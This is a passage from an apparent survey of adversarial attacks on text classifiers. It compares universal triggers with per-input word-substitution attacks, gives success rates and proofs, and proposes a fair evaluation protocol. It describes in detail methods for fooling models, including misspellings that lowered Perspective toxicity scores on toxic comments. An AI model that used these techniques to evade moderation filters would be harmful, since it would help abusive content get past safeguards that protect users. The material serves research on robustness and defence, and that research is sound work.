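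The team then used DistFlip to alter 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer labeled them toxic, and submitted the results to Google's Perspective. The average toxicity score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the toxic label. Some of these only became "uncertain", which covers scores from 0.3 to 0.7. For example, changing "die" to "dke" in one comment lowered its score from 0.82 to 0.32. Human readers still judged 87.6% of the altered toxic comments to be toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

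DistFlip needs no queries to Perspective because it uses the team's own classifier to determine when to stop. But the paper gives no Perspective scores for the texts HotFlip produces or for simple misspellings of the insults, so it is unclear how much of the 42% depends on what the network learned. Toxic comments may also be an easy case, since many of them contain the same insults.

### A dictionary of substitutions

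Data from earlier attacks can also reduce the number of queries a word search needs. In *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, Li and Yang (2022) kept all the queries from earlier texts, successful or not, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts from a text's words whether it will fool the victim. The regression's weights then rank the words of the next text, so the attack no longer needs TextFooler's deletion queries. Against BERT on IMDB, this lowered the average number of queries from 1,134 to 430 and slightly lowered after-attack accuracy. A second change, which reuses information only within a single text, lowered the average to 404.

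The new ranking probably doesn't explain the whole saving. Deleting each word of an average IMDB review takes only about 215 queries, and the attack with the new ranking changed 8.7% of words instead of 6.1%, which should have required extra queries. Some other setting may also have differed.

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, prepared the replacements in advance too:

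1. They took the 200 most frequent words in IMDB, leaving out stop words and names.
2. For each word, they took 100 reviews that contain it and ran a modified TextFooler that replaces this word first, until they had 100 successful attacks on each review.
3. They scored every substitution and built one dictionary for positive reviews and another for negative ones.
4. To attack a new review, they apply its highest-scoring substitutions one after another until the prediction changes or they have tried 30. They then undo any that turn out to be unnecessary.

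The score for replacing w with w′ is

C + L + F − S ± ε.

C is the drop in the correct label's probability. L is the substitution's weight in a linear model, adapted from LIME, that imitates the victim. F is the number of times w′ changed the prediction, divided by the number of times the attack replaced w with anything. S is meant to penalise changes in meaning, although the printed formula has the wrong sign and would reward them. The last term raises or lowers the score according to how the substitution performs in later attacks.

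The two dictionaries have little in common, even when one of them is reversed. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" helps turn a positive prediction negative, but the reverse swap doesn't help turn a negative prediction positive, partly because "brainy" is so rare.

On 1,000 IMDB reviews, the dictionary attack succeeded against BERT 98.5% of the time with an average of 29.1 queries. After 2,000 more attacks had adjusted the scores, it succeeded 99.7% of the time with an average of 27.5 queries. The closest competing method, E2A, learns in advance which words to replace but not what to replace them with. It succeeded 99.4% of the time with an average of 39.3 queries, so preparing the replacements as well reduces the number of queries by about 30%.

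The saving over TextFooler is less certain. Enhos and colleagues report 106.7 queries for TextFooler, about half of what it needs just to rank the words of an average IMDB review. Either the reviews were shorter than usual or the count omits some queries.

Preparing the dictionary also takes many queries. The procedure calls for 200 × 100 × 100, or 2 million, successful attacks, each of which takes at least one query. If the attacker ran them all on the victim model, saving 79 queries per text compared with TextFooler would make up for the preparation only after about 25,000 texts. Preparing the dictionary on a similar model avoids this problem, and the attack still succeeded 97.7% of the time with 31.2 queries.

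On average, five English teachers gave 95.6% of the altered texts their original label. They rated the texts' similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5, and often called the new wording clunky or unnatural.

### Rules that apply wherever a pattern occurs

A replacement rule needs no feedback from the victim once someone has found it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, built such rules to help developers find errors in their models. They began with an instance-specific attack, which paraphrases a sentence by translating it into Portuguese or French and back, and kept the paraphrases that changed the prediction. To measure whether a paraphrase x′ means the same as the original x, they used

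S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)),

where P(x′ | x) is the probability that the translation models turn x into x′. Dividing by the probability of getting x back unchanged makes scores comparable between sentences.

Each successful paraphrase then yields several candidate rules. If "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?", the candidates include "What" → "Which", "What color" → "Which color" and "What" → "Which" before any noun. The next step discards rules that preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time. The first candidate fails because it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" From the remaining rules, an algorithm picks a small set that changes as many different predictions as possible, and a person rejects any that alter the meaning.

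These are some of the rules for a small sentiment classifier trained on film reviews:

| Rule | Correct predictions changed |
|---|---|
| "is" → "was" | 4% |
| "movie" → "film" | 2% |
| "film" → "movie" | 1% |
| "this" → "that" | 1% |

The percentages are low partly because they count all correct predictions, including those for sentences that don't contain the pattern. Several rules together change more predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with training in machine learning or language processing to review the rules. The sets they accepted, of up to ten rules each, changed 10.9% of the correct predictions on average, compared with 3.3% for rules the same people wrote themselves. Searching for a separate paraphrase of each sentence produced an acceptable adversarial example 26% of the time, so the accepted rules' rate was roughly two-fifths of that.

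Shared weaknesses like these can be fairly easy to fix. When the team applied 16 accepted rules to the training data and retrained the classifier, its error rate on sentences altered by the rules fell from 12.6% to 3.4%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered sentences.

Rules can also work on letters. Li, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification*, combined up to 30 small edits into one sequence. One edit finds "i" and "l" in a word and inserts an "a" after them, which turns "film" into "filam". The attack applies the edits in order and makes at most five changes to a text. The best sequence changed 38.67% of a convolutional network's predictions on MR, while the best for a second network changed just over 20%. Single edits changed 3% at most, because many matched nothing in the text. The paper describes no separate test set,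 so the rates on new reviews could be lower.

### One vector for every token

Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, came closest to the universal perturbations used on images. They looked for a single vector δ to add to the embedding of every token in every text. The aim is to maximise the average of

J(e(x) + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where e(x) + δ means that each token's embedding moves by δ. Adding the same vector to each token lets the attack work on texts of any length. The search moves δ along the gradient of the average loss and shortens it whenever it exceeds the limit.

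With a limit of 0.2, the vector lowered BERT's accuracy on SST from 92.9% to 58.5%. With a random vector of the same length, accuracy was 93.1%, so the drop came from the vector's direction. A tenth of the training data was enough to find an effective vector. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 49.9%, about the same as guessing.

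Learning a separate vector for each word in the vocabulary did less damage than learning one shared vector, even though the separate vectors could all have been identical. This is probably because each word's vector improves only when that word occurs in the training texts, while the shared vector improves with every token.

Adding δ to the embedding of "film" is not yet an attack on text, because no token has the resulting embedding. Rounding to the nearest token would usually give "film" again, since δ is short compared with the distances between words. On SST, about 84% of a token's five nearest neighbours stayed the same after the shift.

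To produce actual text, Gao and Oates find each token's closest neighbour after the shift. They then swap one token per sentence, the one farthest from its new neighbour, so the perturbation is no longer the same for every input. They report no success rate for this step, only five examples from a dataset where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. In one, "the bears sniffed" became "a bears sniffed" and BERT changed its answer to ungrammatical, which is correct for the new sentence.

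### How much carries over

To measure how much of an attack is shared between inputs, researchers should compare fixed rules with a full search that uses the same synonyms and limits. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues came close to this test in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020). They tried every allowed WordNet synonym for every word in the training texts and recorded the average effect on six models combined, which gave them a ranked list of replacements for each label. To attack a new text, they apply the highest-ranked replacements until they have changed 30% of the words, without querying the victim model.

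They also made a second list from the training data alone, using pointwise mutual information (PMI) to compare how strongly each word and its synonym are associated with each label. The table shows success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Victim and dataset | PMI rules | Rules from six models | PWWS | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 models, AG's News | 39.6% (0) | 69.0% (0) | 69.1% (176) | 82.4% (381) |
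| BERT, AG's News | 19.7% (0) | 33.0% (0) | 33.2% (178) | 65.5% (498) |
| 63 models, MR | 79.0% (0) | 87.7% (0) | 92.0% (98) | 95.8% (131) |
| BERT, MR | 45.1% (0) | 58.3% (0) | 78.5% (98) | 92.8% (167) |

On AG's News, the fixed rules matched PWWS without any queries. Against BERT, they had about half the genetic algorithm's success rate on AG's News and nearly two-thirds on MR. The comparison slightly favours the rules, which always use the full 30% because they get no signal to stop, whereas a search can stop at its first success. Some rules also change the tone of a review, for example by replacing "average" with "mediocre".

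Much of what carries over seems to come from the training data, since counting words produced most of the effect on MR. One of the rules Yuan and colleagues list replaces "brilliant" with "brainy". Enhos and colleagues found the same substitution using a different collection of film reviews.

An attacker who can query the victim model gains less from what it learned on earlier texts. *RL-ATTACK* trained BERT's word predictor to propose tokens that lower the victim's score, then used it in an ordinary search on new SNLI pairs. This reduced the victim's accuracy to 2.0% with an average of 13 queries. But the same search without this training reduced accuracy to 5.7% with 18 queries, so most of the drop came from searching each text separately.

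A substantial part of an attack is therefore shared across texts, at least for sentiment and news topics, but that part consists mostly of many small weaknesses that each affect a few texts. A long list of rules can exploit them because different rules apply depending on the words in each text, whereas a single fixed phrase stays the same for every text.

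## Why success on single inputs does not predict success on all inputs

An instance-specific attack that succeeds on 90% of inputs may use a different perturbation for each one. A universal attack needs one perturbation that works on many inputs. If both attacks are limited to the same set of perturbations, the best universal attack can't succeed more often than the best instance-specific one, and it may succeed far less often. Published results on text often seem to break this rule, usually because the two attacks were allowed different perturbations.

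### The average of the worst cases and the worst case of the average

Let P be the set of allowed perturbations. For an input x that the victim model classifies correctly, let s(x, p) be 1 if perturbation p changes the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. An instance-specific attack can pick the best p for each input, so its highest possible success rate is

A = average over x of [max over p of s(x, p)].

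A universal attack has to settle on one p for all the inputs, so its highest possible success rate is

U = max over p of [average over x of s(x, p)].

The proof that U ≤ A takes three steps:

1. Take any perturbation q in P. For every input x, s(x, q) ≤ max over p of s(x, p), because q is one of the perturbations that the maximum covers.
2. Average both sides over the inputs. The average of s(x, q) is therefore at most A.
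3. This holds for every q in P, including the one with the highest average, which is U. So U ≤ A.

The success rates of single-input and universal attacks are equal only if one perturbation works on every input that any perturbation can change. The same proof works if s is the model's loss instead of 0 or 1.

The gap can be large. Suppose an attacker may put one of four words in front of a review, and each word changes the prediction on a different review. (The example is invented.)

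| Word added | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | changed | – | – | – | 25% |
| gravel | – | changed | – | – | 25% |
| Thursday | – | – | changed | – | 25% |
| umbrella | – | – | – | changed | 25% |
| Best word for each review | changed | changed | changed | changed | 100% |

The instance-specific attack succeeds on every review, while the best universal attack succeeds on one in four.

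A high instance-specific success rate guarantees only a small universal success rate. If P has m perturbations, U is at least A/m, because the best perturbation must account for at least an equal share of the successes. In the example, U equals this minimum, 100%/4. If P were a vocabulary of 30,000 words, an instance-specific rate of 100% would guarantee a universal rate of only about 0.003%.

### Perturbations that several inputs share

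A perturbation can also work on several inputs without working on all of them. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, call a perturbation k-common if it makes the model misclassify at least k inputs. Another invented example has four images and four faint patterns that an attacker can add to them.

| Pattern | Image A | Image B | Image C | Image D | Images misclassified |
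|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | – | wrong | wrong | – | 2 |
| 3 | – | – | – | wrong | 1 |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | 0 |

The best universal attack succeeds on 50% of the images. If the attacker can choose a separate pattern for each image, but only from the 2-common patterns (1 and 2), images A, B and C are vulnerable and the success rate rises to 75%. Allowing 1-common patterns as well adds pattern 3 and raises the rate to 100%.

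Xu and Singh prove that this ordering always holds. Let E(k) be the average loss when the attacker picks the most damaging k-common perturbation for each input, and let κ be the number of inputs that the best universal perturbation makes the model misclassify. Then

U ≤ E(κ) ≤ E(κ − 1) ≤ … ≤ E(1),

where U is now the highest average loss that one perturbation can cause. The best universal perturbation is itself κ-common, so it is among the options for E(κ). Each smaller k keeps all the earlier options and may add more.

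Computing U exactly is impractical, so a defender can train the model to lower one of its upper bounds instead. Ordinary certified training roughly corresponds to lowering E(1), so part of the training goes to perturbations that work on only one image. Xu and Singh's method, CITRUS, targets E(2). For each image in a batch of five, it searches for a damaging perturbation. It then trains the model to classify each image correctly under small changes around the perturbations found for the other four, using the same interval calculation (IBP) as in certificates for word substitutions. It skips the image's own perturbation because any perturbation that also works on another image in the batch is in that other image's set too.

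The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. SABR and TAPS are certified training methods for single inputs.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy under universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 48.9% | 39.1% |
| SABR | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| TAPS | 52.8% | 40.9% |
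| CITRUS | 63.1% | 39.9% |
| CITRUS, with each image's own perturbation added | 50.2% | 40.1% |
| Class-wise universal adversarial training | 94.9% | 1.5% |

The main benefit is higher accuracy on unaltered images. CITRUS had the highest certified accuracy in three of the five settings that Xu and Singh tested, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and was slightly below the best rival in the other two. Adding each image's own perturbation lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 points and barely raised certified accuracy. The 1.5% for adversarial training means that the verifier could prove very little about that model, not that an attack would succeed on the other 98.5% of images.

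Even the certified figures can understate accuracy under a universal attack, because the verifier works on five images at a time and allows a different worst perturbation for each group. In the four-image example, suppose the groups are A with B and C with D. Pattern 1 defeats both A and B, and the best pattern for C and D defeats one of them, so the calculated accuracy is 25%. The true accuracy under the best universal pattern is 50%. With groups of one, the calculation would give 0%, the accuracy under an instance-specific attack.

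Xu and Singh's experiments all use image classifiers, but the inequality also applies to text if both attacks can use the same perturbations.

### Why the inequality rarely applies to published results on text

Images in a dataset usually have the same size, so one pattern can be applied to all of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that texts vary in length, which is why universal attacks on text need their own definition of "the same perturbation". A trigger can serve as that perturbation because an attacker can put it in front of any text, whereas replacing "stale" with "musty" is possible only in a text that contains "stale".

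Let S(x) be the set of altered texts that an instance-specific attack is allowed to make from x. The inequality holds if the universal perturbation always turns x into a member of S(x). For TextFooler, S(x) contains only texts with replaced words. A text with a trigger added in front is never one of them, so neither attack's success rate limits the other's.

Two results on SNLI show that comparing success rates directly can be misleading. TFAdjusted, the version of TextFooler with stricter limits, succeeded on 7.2% of pairs. The single word "nobody" reduced another model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.49% to 0.03%, a success rate of more than 99.9%. The universal attack therefore appears almost 14 times as successful as the instance-specific one.

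| | TFAdjusted | "Nobody" |
|---|---|---|
| Victim model | BERT | ESIM, an older network without BERT's pre-training |
| Allowed change | Replace words with close synonyms | Add one word in front of the second sentence |
| Similarity limits | 0.9 for words, 0.98 for sentences, plus a grammar check | None |
| Correct labels tested | All three | Entailment |
| Access during the search | Scores | Gradients |

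The limits alone could explain most of the gap, since Morris and colleagues had a 94.5% success rate with TextFooler's usual limits on the same dataset, also against BERT.

When both kinds of attack can use the same perturbations, the best attacks on single inputs succeed at least as often as the best universal attack. Measured success rates can show the opposite, because a search may miss the best attack. In the FlipJev experiments, for example, universal suffixes did better than separate searches for each document, but each separate search had far fewer queries, and the searches covered a different group of documents. If each separate search had also tried the universal suffix, the separate searches would have done at least as well as that suffix on the same documents.

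### Search inputs and test inputs

A universal trigger is meant to work on new inputs, so researchers have to measure its success rate on inputs that the search didn't use, as Wallace and colleagues did. Instance-specific attacks are tailored to each text, so researchers can report the success rate on the same texts they used in the search.

A weak trigger can look strong by luck if it is tested only on the inputs used to find it. Suppose each of 20,000 candidate words has an independent 10% chance of changing the prediction on any input. If the search scores every word on ten inputs, there is about a 95% chance that at least one word will change six or more predictions. On new inputs, that word would change about 10% of predictions. If the search used 900 inputs, the best word would score about 14%, much closer to its true rate of 10%.

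Arockiaraj and colleagues report accuracy on SST's development set, which the original trigger search also uses. If they ran their own search on that set, they measured accuracy on reviews the search had already used. With hundreds of reviews the effect is probably small, but it is another reason not to compare their triggers directly with those from 2019.

### Similarity and the correct label

The usual measures of similarity suit substitutions better than added text. A trigger leaves every original word in place, so a limit on the share of words replaced does not restrict it. A sentence encoder, by contrast, might be too strict, giving a low score to a review with three nonsense words in front even though a reader would ignore them. A better test for a trigger is whether readers still give the whole text its original label and, if the attacker needs to avoid suspicion, whether they notice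 anything odd.

On SNLI, the original label is often doubtful once the trigger is added. Wallace and colleagues used two models in their search, one of which was DA. The table shows DA's most frequent answer for entailment pairs with different words in front of the second sentence.

| Word added | Most common answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Entailment | 89.5% |
| nobody | Contradiction | 99.4% |
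| never | Contradiction | 95.9% |
| sad | Neutral | 94.2% |
| championship | Neutral | 98.4% |

The same doubt applies to words such as "sad", not just to negations such as "nobody" and "never". Suppose the caption is "a man plays a guitar on stage" and the second sentence is "a man plays music". With "sad" in front, a reader could take the second sentence to mean that the man is sad. The caption doesn't establish that, so neutral would be correct. The model's new answer is an error only if readers ignore the extra word and still answer entailment.

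Substitution attacks can also change the correct label, as when "kid" becomes "girl", but each mistake affects only one text. With a trigger, wrongly assuming that one word leaves the correct label unchanged can invalidate the success rate for a whole class of inputs. A random sample of altered texts that mixes many triggers isn't enough to check this, because readers need to judge each trigger with each correct label.

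Sentiment classification has the same problem when the attack is allowed to use sentiment words. Arockiaraj and colleagues put "bad bad bad" in front of positive reviews, without any search, and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 37.8%.

### Results by class

Most trigger searches push the model towards one label, so they leave out inputs that already have that label. For example, *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020), which proposes using decoys to detect trigger attacks, defines the trigger's objective as the sum of the loss over only the inputs whose correct label differs from the target. By contrast, TextFooler's success rate is usually measured over inputs from every class.

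The choice of test inputs can greatly change a trigger's measured success. With "zoning tapping fiennes" in front, the LSTM classified 29.1% of positive SST reviews correctly. If the same trigger left accuracy on negative reviews at 86.6%, accuracy on an equal mix of the two would be about 58%. An attacker who knew each review's sentiment could use "comedy comedy blutarsky" for negative reviews and bring accuracy on the same mix down to about 26%. Most attackers would know the sentiment of their own text, but the attack would then use two fixed phrases instead of one.

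On SNLI, triggers look stronger than TextFooler if only the classes they target are counted, but weaker if all classes are counted. "Nobody" reduced ESIM's accuracy to 0.03% on entailment pairs and 0.53% on neutral pairs by pushing the model's answers towards contradiction. Accuracy on contradiction pairs was 86.31% without a trigger and presumably stayed there or rose. If each label accounts for a third of the pairs, overall accuracy with "nobody" would be between 29% and 34%. TextFooler reduced the accuracy of its own copy of ESIM to 5.1% on a sample from all three classes, using an average of 58 queries per pair.

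A universal trigger that makes the model give the same answer every time can't reduce accuracy below the share of inputs for which that answer is correct. An instance-specific attack doesn't have this limit, because it can push each input towards a label that is wrong for that input.

### Cost and access

If finding a universal perturbation takes C queries and each separate search takes c, the two approaches use the same number of queries at C/c texts, and the universal attack uses fewer beyond that. In FlipJev, the universal search used about 50,000 queries and each separate search up to 2,000, so the totals could be equal at 25 documents. For a single text, the separate search would use far fewer queries. Reporting only the queries per text leaves out the initial universal search, so a universal attack appears to need almost no queries.

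Single-input attacks also need access to the model for each new text, whereas a known universal trigger works without any queries. Hiding the model's scores, limiting queries or adding noise to the outputs can therefore obstruct a search on a new text but can't stop an attacker who already has a working trigger. The model's owner can block a known trigger phrase, although the attacker could then search for a new one. Blocking a phrase would do nothing against TextFooler, which makes different changes to each text.

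### Other inputs and other models

Jin and colleagues tested transfer between models by taking the altered texts that had fooled one model and giving them to the others without further changes. The tables show the other models' accuracy on these texts and, for comparison, on the ordinary test set.

| IMDB reviews altered to fool | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | | 84.9% | 90.2% |
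| WordLSTM | 74.9% | | 87.9% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 85.1% | |
| Unaltered reviews | 89.7% | 91.2% | 92.2% |

| SNLI pairs altered to fool | InferSent | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| ESIM | 49.4% | | 59.3% |
| BERT | 58.2% | 54.6% | |
| Unaltered pairs | 84.6% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

Models other than the one attacked still classified between 49% and 90% of the altered texts correctly. Reviews altered to fool WordCNN had almost no effect on BERT. Altered texts transferred better on SNLI, but some of that transfer may come from word replacements that changed the correct label, since several good models would then give the same new answer.

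Jin and colleagues write that texts altered to fool BERT transfer better than texts altered to fool other models. Their results support this for only one of the four other models, ESIM. WordCNN was fooled more often by texts altered to fool WordLSTM than by those altered to fool BERT, and InferSent was fooled more often by texts altered to fool ESIM. For WordLSTM, texts altered to fool WordCNN and texts altered to fool BERT worked almost equally well.

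None of these figures measure universality, because each set of replacements stays in the text TextFooler chose it for. An attack can also be universal without transferring to other models. Wallace and colleagues built a trigger that made a question-answering model answer 48.3% of "who" questions with a chosen name. The same trigger worked on only 4.2% for a version of the model with ELMo embeddings. But on SNLI, their triggers worked across both inputs and models.

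In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared universal perturbations with perturbations made for single images, using the same size limit and type of search for both. The universal perturbations transferred less well to other models and seemed to exploit different features. The team added perturbations aimed at randomly chosen classes to images, relabelled each image with its target class, and trained new models on them, so that only the perturbation indicated the new label.

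Models trained on single-image perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, so those perturbations contained a lot of information about the real classes. Models trained on universal perturbations reached at most 23.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. In separate tests, accuracy was 57.1% when two images shared each perturbation, 34.3% when 16 did and 19.1% when 256 did. Requiring a perturbation to work on more images therefore changes what it contains as well as how often it succeeds. These experiments have not shown the same pattern for text, and the strong transfer of SNLI triggers suggests that it may not hold there.

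### What each result implies about robustness

If a proof shows that no perturbation in a set P can change the model's prediction on an input, no universal attack from P can succeed on that input either. If such proofs cover 60% of the inputs that the model classifies correctly, a universal attack from P can succeed on at most the other 40%. This limit doesn't apply to triggers if P contains only word substitutions, because triggers add text to the input. A low success rate in an instance-specific search is weaker evidence than a proof, because the search may have missed perturbations that work.

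Conversely, if a trigger succeeds on 70% of inputs, an instance-specific attack could succeed on at least those inputs by adding the same words. But when a universal attack fails, instance-specific attacks may still succeed. In the example with four reviews, a defender who tested only universal attacks would find a success rate of at most 25% and could easily miss that every review is vulnerable.

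This matters in practice for defences designed against universal attacks. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) found in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that universal perturbations make a few features dominate an image classifier's deeper layers. Their defence fine-tunes the classifier on images altered to have a similar effect. Across seven networks, it reduced the average success rate of universal attacks from 79.4% to 2.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points. Those figures don't measure how well the defence works against an attacker who searches for a separate perturbation for each image.

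Training against single-image perturbations can also protect against universal ones, but it tends to reduce ordinary accuracy more. In the same study, TRADES, an established method of this kind, reduced the universal success rate to 2.2% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points. A simpler version of adversarial training left the success rate at 45.5%. Xu and Singh argue that universal attacks are often the more realistic threat, which would justify a defence that targets them and loses less accuracy. They warn, however, that such a defence could create a false sense of security where attackers can target single inputs.

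### A protocol for a fair comparison

Like any comparison of search methods, a comparison between instance-specific and universal attacks needs fixed constraints. It also needs some steps that neither attack needs on its own:

1. Choose one victim model and keep only inputs that it classifies correctly. Use some of them to search for universal perturbations and keep the rest for testing both attacks.
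2. Define one set of perturbations that fits every input, such as up to three words from a fixed vocabulary, placed at the front. Length and position need to be the same for both attacks. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022), which attacks a classifier of unfair contract terms, varied both, with triggers of three, five and eight tokens at the beginning, middle and end. Position can matter a lot: moving the question-answering trigger for "when" questions from the front of a paragraph to the end reduced its success rate from 39.4% to 13.9%.
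3. Find the best universal perturbation on the search inputs, then apply it unchanged to the test inputs. Run a separate search on each test input with the same set of perturbations and the same access to the model.
4. Let every separate search try the universal perturbation as well. The measured instance-specific rate then can't be lower than the universal one just because of a weak search.
5. Compare the attacks with equal total budgets, and report the cost of preparation separately from the cost of each new text.
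6. Include random words, a neutral phrase and words that openly express the target label as controls.
7. Ask people to label the complete altered texts without telling them which words are new. Report success rates before and after removing texts whose correct label has changed or become unclear.
8. Report results for each correct label and for all labels together, including which wrong labels the model gives.
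9. Test transfer separately by giving the same altered texts to another model without a new search.

Researchers could also vary how many inputs must share a perturbation, starting with one and doubling the group size each time. In the example with four images, groups of one, two and four give success rates of 100%, 75% and 50%. Plotting these success rates for a text classifier would show whether its weaknesses are mostly specific to single texts, shared by small groups of similar texts, or shared by almost all texts.
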